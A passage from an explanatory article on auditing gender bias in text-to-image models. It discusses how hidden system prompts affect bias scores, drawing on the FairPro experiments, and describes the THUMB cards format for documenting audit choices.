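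The reference data may also differ from the model's training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tests how well gender patterns in LAION-400M predict the gender bias of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. Those models were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, so the comparison relies on the two collections being similar.

### Instructions the user does not see

Some newer image models use a language model to interpret the prompt. Developers can give the language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that may tell it to add details such as colour and composition.

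*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with 1,024 prompts and ten images per prompt. A VQA model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score ran from 0, for equal shares, to 1. The four models that used a language model scored higher on average than the four that did not.

That comparison does not show that the language model or its instruction caused the bias, because the models also differ in size and training data. A better test is to change only the instruction. The researchers ran this test on two models, and the table gives the results for prompts that name only an occupation.

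| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| System prompt removed | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed instruction to be fair | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New instruction for each prompt (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the scores by only 0.010 to 0.014, so the original instructions explain little of the bias. A general instruction to be fair made both models slightly worse.

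FairPro, the researchers' own method, prompts the language model to identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a suitable instruction. It lowered the scores by 0.055 and 0.111, although SANA's images also matched their prompts slightly less well. A developer could therefore change an audit's result noticeably by changing the instruction, without retraining the image model, so auditors need to record the system prompt or, for a commercial service, the date of the test.

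Park and colleagues also looked for bias before image generation. They converted the language model's internal representation of neutral prompts back into text, which often contained gendered words. The demographic attributes in this text matched those in the images 64% of the time. This suggests that some assumptions arise while the language model processes the prompt, but agreement alone does not show that these assumptions determine the image.

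### THUMB cards

THUMB cards are a format for recording why an auditor chose a particular test. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, designed them for gender bias in text-to-image models. Each card describes:

1. where people will use the images;
2. how bias might appear there;
3. an example of harmful images;
4. the harms the auditor expects;
5. the measurements that would detect them.

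The harms include leaving a gender out, stereotyping, degrading portrayals, worse service for one gender, and effects on decisions or opportunities. The three published examples follow risk levels in the EU AI Act.

| Use | Risk level | Possible bias | Recommended audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police sketches of suspects | High | Suspects are men unless the prompt says otherwise | Several kinds of measurement, repeated with different seeds and wordings |
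| Health and media campaigns | Limited | The model follows requests for women doctors less reliably | Gender shares against a stated reference, and tests of how well images follow prompts |
| Teaching and creative work | Minimal | Nurses are women by default | A basic check of gender shares, with more tests if needed |

A card could prevent some misleading verdicts. If a company planned to use Gen-4 in a recruitment campaign, its auditor might list stereotyping as an expected harm. The auditor would then need results for each type of job, not just the 46.7% overall share of men. The card would also record the prompts, settings and labeller used to produce those results.

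A card would not determine which reference is right. An auditor of a recruitment campaign might choose equal shares to encourage new applicants, while an auditor of a textbook about the present workforce might prefer labour statistics. Both could complete the card properly and still disagree about the same images.

The format also does not set a pass mark. Smith and colleagues distinguish between "target fairness", which is defined by an ideal, and "threshold fairness", which also includes a limit on how far a model may depart from it. They found that most research does not set a threshold. In one test they cite, only eight of 43 occupations were within five percentage points of US workforce figures. More occupations could have passed with the same images if the tolerance had been wider.

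THUMB cards offer little help with defaults that nobody expects, because the auditor must list possible harms in advance. The accompanying catalogue contains 38 ways of measuring gender bias, 28 of which start by assigning a gender to the people in the images. It includes *OpenBias*, but only as a way to measure gender, so an auditor following the catalogue would not use it to look for other defaults, such as yellow trains. Luna and colleagues suggest extending the cards to other attributes. They have not yet tested the format with developers or auditors, so it is unclear whether two auditors assessing the same use would choose the same harms and measurements.
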